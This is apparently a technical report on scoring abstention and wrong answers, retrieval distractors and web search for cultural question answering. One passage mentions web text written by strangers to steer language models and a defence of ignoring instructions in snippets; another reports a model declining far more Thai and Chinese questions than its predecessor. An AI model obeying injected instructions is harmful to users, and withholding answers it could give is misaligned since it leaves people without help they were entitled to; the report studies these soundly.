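Ranked by right answers alone, GPT-5.5 is first and Opus 4.7 is last. The whole ranking reverses at λ = 1, where a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right answer adds. Opus 4.7 gets 8.6 fewer questions right per hundred than Opus 4.6, but also 12.4 fewer wrong, so it scores higher than Opus 4.6 once λ exceeds 8.6/12.4, or about 0.69. It overtakes GPT-5.5 at about 0.73.

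At λ = 3, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would all score higher by declining every question. A model's total score is positive only when λ is less than its ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 1.8 for Opus 4.7, 1.3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.9% right, 29.6% wrong).

Small models reach that limit much sooner. On MSQA's 84 French questions, a version of Mistral 7B scored 22.62%, or 19 right. If it answered the other 65 wrongly instead of declining any, its total would turn negative once λ passed about 0.29. But small models that know equally much can differ greatly in how often they decline. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%. At λ = 1, Llama therefore scores 8.8 and Gemma −19.9.

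Chen and colleagues rank models by F, which implicitly penalises wrong answers. F equals 2R/(1 + C), where R is answer recall and C is coverage, so attempting one more question raises F only if the chance of answering it correctly is more than half the current F. For Opus 4.7, whose F is 49.0%, that threshold is 24.5%, equivalent to a penalty λ of about 0.32. F therefore rewards many guesses that a penalty of 1 would discourage. GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of both Claude models on F.

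### The risk-coverage curve

Each MSQA result describes a model at a single level of caution. A builder can often adjust that level by setting how confident the system must be before it answers. Researchers plot a risk-coverage curve to see the effect of every possible setting. They sort the answers from most to least confident, then calculate the share of wrong answers among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. This share is the risk, or 100% minus precision, and it is plotted on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis.

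Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into five groups of 20. The most confident group contains 19 right answers, and the next four contain 16, 12, 8 and 3. The table shows what happens as the system releases one more group at a time:

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 |
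| 40% | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 35 | 30 | **20** |
| 60% | 47 | 13 | 21.7% | 47 | **34** | 8 |
| 80% | 55 | 25 | 31.3% | 55 | 30 | −20 |
| 100% | 58 | 42 | 42% | **58** | 16 | −68 |

Under the answering rule, the best coverage is 100% with no penalty, 60% with a penalty of λ = 1 and 40% with λ = 3. At λ = 1, for example, the system should release only the first three groups, because they are the only ones in which more than half the answers are right.

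The threshold applies to each additional answer, not to the average across all released answers. At 80% coverage, 69% of the released answers are right, which is above the 50% threshold for λ = 1. But only 8 of the last 20 (40%) are right, so releasing them lowers the score from 34 to 30.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 21.0 more questions per hundred than Claude Opus 4.7 and got 8.6 more right. The extra correct answers equal about 41% of the extra attempts, which is the threshold at λ = 0.69, where the two models tie. This compares only their totals, since the models may have got different questions right.

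The curve slopes upwards only if confident answers are right more often than less confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve is flat, and abstaining loses right answers without making the rest more reliable. This is a danger with questions about culture. On MSQA, most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A builder who used those reports as p in the answering rule would release far too many answers, so estimating p is a separate problem.

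### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The models work without retrieval, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so λ is 1. A partly right answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen sharply. On the version in use in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 next with 43.

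The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by all questions or all attempts. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. This shows that a very small model can avoid wrong answers by declining, but not that MiniCPM5-1B knows the most, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

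*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the new Google model had the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. That leaves at most 55% that it did not get right, and it answered 4.2% of those wrongly, so it was wrong on no more than about 2.3% of all questions. Its rate is therefore a much greater achievement than MiniCPM5-1B's.

*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark from Meta for systems that use retrieval, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a successful answer would be perfect, answering raises the expected score when the chance of success is above 50%. If it would be only acceptable, the threshold rises to 67%, because there is less to gain for the same risk. An empty response caused by a system error counts as a missing answer, so it gets the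 same score as "I don't know" or a request for clarification.

Do Rosario and colleagues used a stricter penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%, to compare three commercial retrieval systems:

| System | Right | Abstained | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 |

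Gemini has the most right answers but falls behind OpenAI under the penalty. Much of this gap comes from an additional rule. For the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, Do Rosario and colleagues counted every attempted answer as wrong, even if it was true. Without that rule, OpenAI would score about 0.87 and Gemini about 0.85. The rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own files, but would be a poor choice for a cultural assistant whose users want the right answer. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product came last.

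All these schemes treat every error as equally harmful, and most treat declining to answer as harmless. Overall rankings also depend on how each measure is weighted. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its general index of models and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on the penalised test and still lose ground in the general ranking. The weights may suit a comparison of general-purpose models, but a builder can't use them to judge how much an error will harm a particular group of users.

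### Who should set the penalty

Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for a lift's capacity. The harm from wrong answers to cultural questions also varies. An error about a favourite snack may spoil a quiz, but one about mourning customs could offend a grieving family. Because the model's developer cannot foresee all these uses, the builder of the finished system is better placed to set the penalty λ, preferably after asking the people who will rely on it how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer. Different topics may well need different penalties.

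Those users should also say how much a refusal harms them. If an abstention loses δ points instead of scoring zero, answering is worthwhile when p exceeds (λ − δ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and δ = 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. The penalty δ may be high for a user with no other source of help and is almost zero for someone who can ask a neighbour.

Separating the estimate of p from the choice of λ would also help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to output a confidence estimate along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the confidence estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the estimates are reliable, a quiz writer and a funeral director can use the same model with different thresholds.

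Even with a well-chosen threshold, a model can refuse far more questions about some countries than others. Suppose it is at least 75% sure of its answer to 80 of 100 questions about the United States, but to only 20 of 100 about Ethiopia. At λ = 3, it refuses 20 of the questions about the United States and 80 of those about Ethiopia, though the answers it gives may be equally reliable for both. Lowering the threshold for Ethiopia would reduce refusals, but the additional answers would be wrong more often. Only better sources can improve both coverage and precision.

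Claude Opus 4.7's results on MSQA suggest that the harm can vary widely by language. Its F was 68.9% in French but 16.9% in Thai and 11.3% in Chinese, where Opus 4.6 had scored 51.0% and 43.9% respectively. Since answer recall cannot be higher than F, Opus 4.7 answered at most 17% of the Thai questions correctly, while Opus 4.6 answered at least 34% correctly. Chen and colleagues do not report refusals by language, but a sharp rise in refusals likely explains the drop, because Opus 4.7 declined more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 overall. If so, the newer model's better total at λ = 1 came partly from withholding answers that Thai speakers could previously get.

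A refusal does less harm if it tells the user where else to look. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model explains how to find reliable information. For a question about Thai mourning customs, the system could output NO_ANSWER internally and show the user either a link to a Thai cultural institution or the most relevant passage it found, clearly marked as not answering the question.

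## Building a local knowledge base that does not mislead the model

Adding texts to a local knowledge base gives the search more chances to find an answer, but it also adds distractors. A builder controls this balance by choosing the sources and languages, the passage size, the embedding model, the number of passages in the prompt, and the rules for ranking and filtering them. Distractors harm small models more than large ones, so settings that suit a large model may be wrong for a small one.

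### How a distractor spoils a right answer

Suppose a small model would correctly answer "doner kebab" to the street-food question about Azerbaijan without any retrieved text. The search then finds a passage about street food in neighbouring Georgia, where khachapuri, a cheese-filled bread, is popular. The passage ranks near the top because it shares most of its words with the question, and it names a plausible answer. Because the model is prompted to answer from the passages, it may treat this one as evidence and output "khachapuri". An article on railways would do much less harm because it names no food.

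Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure this danger. They give a model a question and a single passage that does not contain the answer, with an instruction to output NO-RESPONSE in such cases. The distracting effect of the passage is

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. A model that answers from its own knowledge also raises this figure, so they use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

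One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A large model wrote a distracting passage that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls its connection to the song a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was between 0.97 and 1 for three models with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 to 0.44 for models with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. Falcon 3 (3 billion parameters) answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained a passage naming the right film.

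The researchers then measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Every prompt contained a passage with the answer. Some also contained a weak distractor (DE below 0.2) or a hard one (DE above 0.8):

| Model | Parameters | Answer passage alone | With weak distractor | With hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
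| Falcon 3 | 3 billion | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 7 billion | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

The smallest models did about as well as the largest when given only the right passage. Adding a single hard distractor lowered their scores by about 11 points, compared with 6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The gap is probably wider in practice, because the researchers determined which passages were hard separately for each model, and small models are likely to encounter hard distractors more often. For example, the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage is hard for all three of the smallest models but not for the largest.

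Distractors may harm accuracy even more when no passage contains the answer. Amiraz and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. The first copy was trained on ordinary search results and the second on highly distracting passages, with the answer missing from all five in half the cases. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. When no passage contained the answer, the original model answered 38.0% of the questions correctly, the first copy 36.9% and the second 54.1%. Training on 800 unrelated questions can hardly have added so many quiz answers to the second copy, so the model must already have stored them and failed to give them when distractors were present.

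With this training, the model may have learned to answer from memory when it should abstain, because the target output was always the true answer, even when no passage supported it.

*MUDDLE* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that irrelevant text can do harm, including a 2023 finding by Shi and colleagues that it easily distracts language models. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues found that the harm depends on how the text relates to the question, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that some off-topic documents even helped. The newer measurements use English factual questions, so the effect on questions about culture could be larger or smaller. Questions about culture have unusually many potential distractors, because a passage about the same habit in any other country can mislead the model.

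### Sources and languages

No later step can retrieve an answer that is missing from the sources. Wikipedia is the usual starting point, but its coverage is uneven. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) used 5,848 articles on Latin American culture from the Spanish Wikipedia, of which 1,306 were about music and only 140 about crafts. They point out that such numbers reflect what editors chose to write about, and that Wikipedia under-represents oral traditions.

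Local newspapers, school menus, forums and social-science journals are more likely to contain answers about everyday habits. A builder can also ask residents directly and store their replies as short passages. This may raise retrieval recall more than thousands of extra encyclopedia entries would, with far fewer distractors. Builders can also combine sources, as in the four-source knowledge base that *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compares with web search. The benefit can be large when the right text reaches the model. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) found that every model it tested on Bengali culture improved substantially when given context.

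A source can be accurate and still add mostly distractors. A history of Mexican education won't name a common school snack, but it repeats the words "Mexico", "school" and "children". Travel guides often describe what visitors eat, and older books describe habits that have since changed. Bogdanova and colleagues suspected that some kind of noise in their Spanish database had lowered the multiple-choice score.

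The choice of language affects recall just as strongly. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (2026) compares three methods. Translating the question into English and searching English text gives limited coverage. Chen and colleagues likewise found little English evidence for MSQA's questions. Searching texts in several languages finds more but can put inconsistent passages into the prompt. The best-performing method also searches in several languages, but translates the retrieved documents into one language before the model answers.

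Translation suits a small model that handles English much better than Amharic. However, it can replace a dish's local name with a vague description such as "flatbread", which a grader may reject. Keeping the original word in brackets beside the translation avoids this.

When one index holds every language and country, passages about 30 countries also compete for the same few places in the prompt. *CORAL* (2026) avoids this by having a language model, the "planner", select a few culturally suitable collections for each question. This should remove many irrelevant passages about other countries, but if the planner picks the wrong collections, the search cannot find the answer. When the user has stated a country, filtering passages by a country tag narrows the search in the same way with less computation.

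### Passage size, embedding model and number of passages

Longer passages are easier to retrieve but harder to answer from, according to earlier work that *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) reviews. A whole article on Mexican food probably names the right snack somewhere, which raises retrieval recall. But it also names fifty other foods, and each can mislead the model as a separate distractor would.

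Very short passages can also lack necessary context. The sentence "Most families eat it in the morning with tea" may answer a question about breakfast, but it doesn't name the dish or the country. The search may miss it, or the model may apply it to the wrong place. Starting every passage with the article's title and the country largely solves this and adds only a few tokens. After trying several settings, Poulenard and colleagues chose passages of up to 512 tokens, overlapping by 64, and put five of them in each prompt.

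A better embedding model ranks more answer passages near the top, which raises retrieval recall. But Amiraz and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the irrelevant results of a strong search system mislead models more than those of a weak one. An irrelevant passage that gets past a good embedding model must look very much like an answer, so the model that writes the answer can also mistake it for one. Builders should therefore compare embedding models by how many final answers are right, as well as by retrieval recall.

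The embedding model must also handle the languages in the knowledge base. Poulenard and colleagues used jina-embeddings-v3, a multilingual model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, while comparable models accept only 512. If the embedding model was trained on little Hausa, Hausa passages get unreliable vectors, and the search may rank them almost at random.

Retrieving more passages can never lower retrieval recall, but each extra passage adds less. Suppose the search finds an answer for 65 of 100 questions with k = 3 and for 70 with k = 5. The larger setting puts the answer in the prompt for five more questions, but it also adds two passages to each of the other 95 prompts, and most of those will be distractors.

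Amiraz and colleagues found that the highest-ranked irrelevant passages are on average the most distracting. Making k very small therefore doesn't solve the problem, because cutting it from 5 to 3, for example, tends to remove the less harmful irrelevant passages and keep the worst. A small k still helps by shortening the prompt, and it works best when the ranking is good.

### Ranking and the region bonus

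Many systems rank passages by combining two scores. The first, BM25, counts the question's words in each passage, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for the passage's length. It reliably finds exact names such as "Chuseok". The second is the similarity between the embedding vectors of the question and the passage, which finds passages that express the same idea in different words. Using both usually raises recall, because each finds passages that the other misses.

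Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, add a bonus for passages that mention the region in the question. Their formula is

final score = (0.4 × keyword score + 0.6 × semantic score) × (1 + region bonus),

where the region bonus is 0.3 if the passage mentions the region and 0 otherwise. The five passages with the highest final scores go into the prompt.

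The next table applies the formula to the street-food question about Azerbaijan. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Passage | Keyword | Semantic | Before bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian street food; names khachapuri | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Guide to Baku; names doner stalls but never mentions "Azerbaijan" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Street food in Azerbaijan; names doner | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
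| Wedding banquets in Azerbaijan; no street food | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

As intended, the bonus raises the article on street food in Azerbaijan from third place to first, replacing the passage about Georgia.

Now suppose that the knowledge base doesn't contain that article. With k = 2 and no bonus, the prompt would contain the Georgian passage and the guide to Baku, which has the answer. With the bonus, the wedding passage ranks first and the guide is left out, so both passages in the prompt are distractors. The guide is left out only because its author didn't name the country, assuming that readers know where Baku is.

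The bonus can also raise the score of a passage about the wrong country. If the Georgian passage mentions that "neighbouring Azerbaijan" has different tastes, its score rises to 0.73 × 1.3, or 0.95, and it ranks first again. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may fail when the region is only implied or is mentioned only superficially. Tagging each passage with the country it is about would handle all these cases better than searching for the country's name.

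The two scores also need a common scale. BM25 has no fixed maximum and often exceeds 10, while cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. The Simorgh paper doesn't mention rescaling. Without rescaling, the keyword score would almost entirely determine the combined score, despite its smaller weight.

Some systems re-rank the best results with a second model that reads the question and each passage together. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on the top 20 passages and found that it increased the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages near the top. Re-ranking can still improve answers if it moves enough passages containing the answer into the prompt, but only a test of the final answers will show whether it does.

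### Filtering passages

Filtering out weak passages after ranking reduces distractors, but it can lower retrieval recall by discarding the only passage with the answer. In *CORAL*, a language model called the "critic" scores each passage for relevance, usefulness, clarity and fit with the cultural context, then discards the poor ones. If the remaining passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, a planner chooses different collections, rewrites the search query and tries again.

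This adds several model calls per question, which could slow down a laptop system. A small critic may also accept the same distractors that would have misled it when answering. The builder should therefore apply simple rules first, such as discarding passages tagged with another country.

Filters can also remove parts of a passage. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a method that retrieves passages of any size and then passes only the useful content to the model. The search can therefore benefit from long passages without the model having to read them in full.

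Adding a warning to the prompt takes even less work. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a system for generating cultural norms, places one above three retrieved statements, saying that they "may describe a different country, group, or situation" and that the model should not copy those that don't fit. A builder shouldn't rely on a warning alone with a very small model, since Falcon 3 named the wrong film from a passage that explicitly denied the connection.

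### Retrieval at SemEval-2026

The competition entries show how hard it is for retrieval to help on questions about culture, even with large models. The winning short-answer system, from team king001, searches large knowledge bases for each region with the embedding model text-embedding-v4 (Jin, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7*). It first identifies the region, question type and main intent, then gives the best passages to GPT-5.2-chat.

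This system only tied with plain GPT-4.1 on the new questions, but each scored higher on some groups of questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues list king001 as 16.6 points ahead on Spanish questions about Ecuador and 10.4 ahead in Basque. It was 14.2 points behind on Tamil questions about Singapore and 6.0 behind in French. Without scores for GPT-5.2-chat alone, we can't tell which differences came from the retrieved text and which from the newer model.

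king001 scored between 93.6% and 100% on the question sets published in 2024, and its overall score of 78.77 averages these results with those on the new sets. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer commercial models had trained on the public questions, and therefore rely on the new sets. A copy of the public answers in a knowledge base would also inflate scores, so anyone testing a system on BLEnD should search the knowledge base for those answers first.

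*chengtang at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Tang, Meng and Jin, 2026) describes a multiple-choice contest entry from a team that shares two members with king001. The system combined GPT-5.2 Chat with Gemini 3 Flash and used a small, hand-built knowledge base for each region. It scored 96.35% overall but had trouble with Moroccan Arabic and with subjective questions about daily life in Japan. Both models are strong, so they might have scored nearly as well without passages from the knowledge base.

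Simorgh used a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It compares the model's scores for the letters A to D and selects the highest, so it cannot abstain. Simorgh averaged 77.0% on the new multiple-choice sets, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues believe retrieval narrowed the gap between well-documented and poorly documented languages, but they don't report scores for Qwen3-14B alone. They concede that large gaps remain for languages such as Amharic and Hausa.

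Team CultRAG (Aditya Singh and Rickarya Das) compared results with and without retrieval, also on multiple-choice questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that retrieval improved CultRAG's results for under-represented cultures such as Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered them for the UK and the US. They don't report how large these effects were.

The gain-loss formula predicts this pattern. GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 42% of English short-answer questions about Ethiopia and about 80% of those about the US. If the gain rate were 30% and the loss rate 10% for both countries, retrieval would raise the Ethiopia score to 55% and lower the US score to 78%.

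CultRAG proposes retrieving only when the model is unsure, adding texts where coverage is poor, considering the question's intent and re-ranking the results. Retrieving only when the model is unsure targets the losses most directly, but it depends on a good estimate of the model's confidence. Re-ranking is less certain to help because it can bring more distracting passages to the top.

### Text passages or a knowledge graph

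A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (doner kebab, popular in, Azerbaijan), instead of passages. Triples are short and easy to inspect, so they might keep distractors out of the prompt. Poulenard and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model.

They tested it on LatamQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture written from the same 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. Each article supplies one question, with one right answer and three wrong ones. A program called KGGen used a larger language model to extract triples from the articles and merge duplicate names. The researchers then compared several ways of supplying this knowledge:

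| Method | Accuracy | Share of closed-book errors removed (net) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 60.17% | – |
| Most similar triples, as text | 75.60% | 39% |
| G-Retriever with the standard graph | 89.71% | 74% |
| G-Retriever with the benchmark-aware graph | 91.41% | 78% |
| Text passages | 93.38% | 83% |

The paper's abstract gives 72% for the standard graph, but its conclusion gives 74%, which matches the accuracy figures.

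G-Retriever selects a connected group of triples by balancing their similarity to the question against a penalty for including more links. A small neural network turns this group into a vector, which the system places before the question as if it were part of the prompt. The researchers trained this network on some of the LatamQA questions and tested it on others. The text-passage method scored higher without such training.

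The training also explains much of the graph's success. When the researchers gave the model the selected triples as plain text, without the trained vector, accuracy fell to 73.10%. Replacing the graph network with a simple average of the triples' vectors barely changed accuracy (89.50%). The vector may therefore have improved how the model approached this kind of question, as well as supplying information about Latin America.

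For the benchmark-aware graph, the researchers gave KGGen the names and relations in LatamQA's questions as hints, which made it more likely to keep the facts that the test covers. The experiment is useful because it shows that the standard extraction had thrown away relevant facts. But a builder doesn't know exactly what users will ask, so 78% is not a fair estimate of what a new graph would achieve.

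The test also favours retrieval from Wikipedia in general. Every question comes from an article in the knowledge base, so the knowledge base always contains the answer. The search covers only articles in the right category, such as music or dance. The search query includes the four answer options, and the correct one probably appears in the passage. A question about what Chilean children take to school would have none of these advantages. The 83% measures how well a 3-billion-parameter model can use text when the search is made easy.

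Food was the only large category in which the graph clearly beat passages, by 93.04% to 87.37%. Poulenard and colleagues attribute this to noise in the text search, where many passages share the same vocabulary. Recipes from different countries list the same maize, beans and chillies, so a search for one can easily return another. A builder whose users ask mainly about food might therefore benefit from triples, or from passages reduced to a dish, a country and an occasion.

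The graph also shortened the average prompt from 2,814 tokens to 875, which matters on a slow machine. Extracting the triples with the larger model cost about €72 in fees. For most small projects, passages are still the better first choice, since they scored higher and need no extraction or training.

### Auditing a knowledge base by country

Because retrieval can help with one country and harm with another, a builder should test each country separately before switching the knowledge base on:

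1. **Collect questions from residents.** Aim for at least 100 per country, covering the topics users will ask about. Residents should write them without looking at the knowledge base, or the test will favour it as LatamQA does. Set aside half for the final check, and search the knowledge base for copied questions and answers.

2. **Count the passages by country and topic.** A country with 300 passages on history and two on food is not ready for questions about food, whatever its total.

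3. **Test the search without the model.** For each question, have a resident mark every retrieved passage as containing an acceptable answer, naming a plausible wrong answer, or doing neither. The first group gives retrieval recall, and the second shows where the dangerous distractors are.

4. **Find the passages that mislead this particular model.** Give it each wrong passage alone with the question, and record the probability that it outputs NO_ANSWER, as Amiraz and colleagues do. This is cheap because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. Passages that repeatedly score above 0.8 need a country tag, a clearer opening sentence or removal.

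5. **Compare answers with and without the knowledge base, question by question.** Count the answers gained and lost, and keep abstentions separate from errors.

6. **Decide for each country.** Switch the knowledge base on only where it improves the score at the chosen penalty λ. Repeat the test on the questions set aside, and again after any change to the sources, embedding model or answering model.

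Suppose that a model attempts every question and step 5 gives these results for 100 questions per country:

| Country | Right both times | Gained | Lost | Wrong both times | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 36 | 18 | 6 | 40 | +12 |
| United States | 74 | 4 | 9 | 13 | −5 |

If the knowledge base made no real difference, a split as uneven as Ethiopia's 18 to 6 would occur only about once in 44 tests, so the builder can switch it on for Ethiopian questions with some confidence. A split as uneven as the 9 to 4 for the United States would occur about once in four tests. That is weak evidence of harm, but there is no evidence of benefit, so the model should answer US questions without the knowledge base until its sources improve. The builder should also check the six Ethiopian answers that retrieval spoiled, because a single bad passage may have caused several of them.

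## Adding live web search

A local knowledge base contains only what its builder collected. A search engine covers far more text, including local newspapers and forums that few builders would think to index, so it should find answers to more questions about everyday life. But the builder loses control over what reaches the model. The program has to write a query, choose a language and region, take snippets or full pages, and insert them into the prompt, and each step can make the answer worse.

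### Writing the query

The simplest search query is the user's question, unchanged. That fails for a question such as "What do people there eat in the morning?", which doesn't name the country. A language model can rewrite the question first, perhaps as "typical breakfast Azerbaijan".

Maxutov, Medeu and Varol (2026), in *Web Search-Enhanced Small Language Models*, compared several ways of writing queries for Qolda, a 4-billion-parameter model built for Kazakh. One of their tests, KazCulture, has 1,334 multiple-choice questions in Kazakh on subjects such as cuisine, clothing and household life. The searches went through Serper, a service that returns Google's results. These are the scores when Qolda answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first:

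| Who wrote the query | Words per query | Words given to Qolda | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 7 | 49.5% |
| Nobody (original question) | 6.9 | 182 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.7 | 133 | 56.3% |
| Qolda | 6.3 | 178 | 63.4% |
| Qolda, trained on Gemini's queries | 5.3 | 196 | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6 | 183 | 70.6% |

Any search was better than none, but queries written by GPT-5-Nano and the untrained Qolda worked less well than the original questions. GPT-5-Nano's queries were longer than the questions, and Google returned over a quarter less text for them, probably because fewer pages matched all the words.

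Short queries can lose information too. One question asks for the name of a bracelet with coloured stones set into an embossed rim on a flat gold or silver surface. The trained Qolda searched for the Kazakh equivalent of "flat gold silver embossed bracelet", leaving out the stones, while Gemini included them in its query.

Training Qolda on about 20,600 of Gemini's queries made Qolda's queries just as short, but its score was still four points lower, so Gemini's advantage must come from more than brevity. A larger model may be better at picking the words that matter, or it may include a likely answer in the query. Including an answer is risky because a search for "hot dogs Azerbaijan" will tend to find pages that mention hot dogs, even if that answer is wrong.

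### Choosing the language and region

Many search services let the program set a language and a country. Without these settings, a Spanish question from Ecuador may return pages about Spain, and an English question about Ethiopia may return advice for tourists. The program therefore needs to get the country from the user or the question.

Searching in the local language is not always best. Maxutov and colleagues also tested Qolda on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, in English and in machine translations into Russian and Kazakh. Search raised its direct-mode score from 42.1% to 51.4% in English and from 37.5% to 39.2% in Russian, but the Kazakh score fell slightly, from 33.4% to 33.0%. They suggest this is because most expert material is in English and the translated questions contain unnatural wording. For Kazakh customs, where searching in Kazakh gained 16 points, the useful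 pages are more likely to be local. The query should therefore be in the language people probably used to write about the subject.

A program can also search in several languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) found that using documents in several languages made answers more consistent across languages and less geopolitically biased than using only documents in the question's language. The retrieval systems it tested favoured documents in the question's language, so a builder may need to run a separate search for each language. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the paper also found that models sometimes interpreted identical documents in line with their own viewpoints.

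Team Models without Borders (Swetha Krishna Sriram and Nirupama Sekar) built their SemEval-2026 system around web searches with region and language settings, which they proposed as a cheaper alternative to retraining a model for each culture. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that the system averaged 82.3% on the new multiple-choice sets, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1 without search. The gap was especially wide on questions about Saudi Arabia (71.2% against 89.4%) and Ireland (75.1% against 91.1%). The organisers don't name the team's underlying model or report its score without search, so these figures can't show whether the settings helped.

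Two other teams that used web text also finished behind GPT-4.1. UTD-HLTRI scored 86.3% on questions about Japan, the only new set it entered, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4.1. VerbaNexAI averaged 10.2%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Bad search results are unlikely to explain a score that low. A fault in how the system formatted or submitted its answers is more likely.

### Taking snippets or full pages

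In the Kazakh experiments, each search supplied up to ten snippets. These totalled about 175 words per KazCulture question, or roughly 18 words each if all ten arrived. Qolda did not receive the rest of the page, even if the answer was in the next sentence. In a sample of 1,200 questions from all the tests, 111 searches returned no snippets.

Snippets are also prone to be distractors, because search engines tend to pick the part of a page that matches the query's words.

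Fetching full pages recovers the missing sentences, but the program has to download each page and remove the menus and adverts, and some sites block automated visitors. Whole pages also contain more distractors. A reasonable compromise is to fetch the first two or three pages, split them into passages and keep the few most similar to the question, as with a local knowledge base. Maxutov and colleagues tested only snippets, so a small model might gain more from search than they found.

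### Putting the results into the prompt

Maxutov and colleagues joined the snippets into one block in Google's order, without filtering or removing duplicates. This is quick but makes it harder for a small model to tell where text about one country ends and text about another begins. Five copies of one claim can also look like five sources that agree. Ordinary code can remove exact duplicates and put the site's name, country and date before each snippet.

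Unlike a knowledge base that the builder has read, the web contains text that strangers wrote to influence language models. Marking the snippets as quoted material and telling the model to ignore any instructions in them reduces the risk from such text, but a small model may still follow those instructions.

### Search compared with a cultural knowledge base

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, by researchers at Google and Washington University in St. Louis, compares models answering closed-book, with a local knowledge base and with web search. The researchers tested the first two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They could test web search only on Gemini, using a Google service that writes the query, runs the search and inserts the results.

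Their knowledge base combined four existing collections: CultureAtlas, Cube, CultureBank (which draws on online communities) and SeeGULL (a collection of stereotypes). One version put all the retrieved passages into the prompt. In a "selective" version, the model first classified each passage as relevant or irrelevant, and the program dropped the irrelevant ones. The researchers also varied whether the query to the knowledge base included the answer options.

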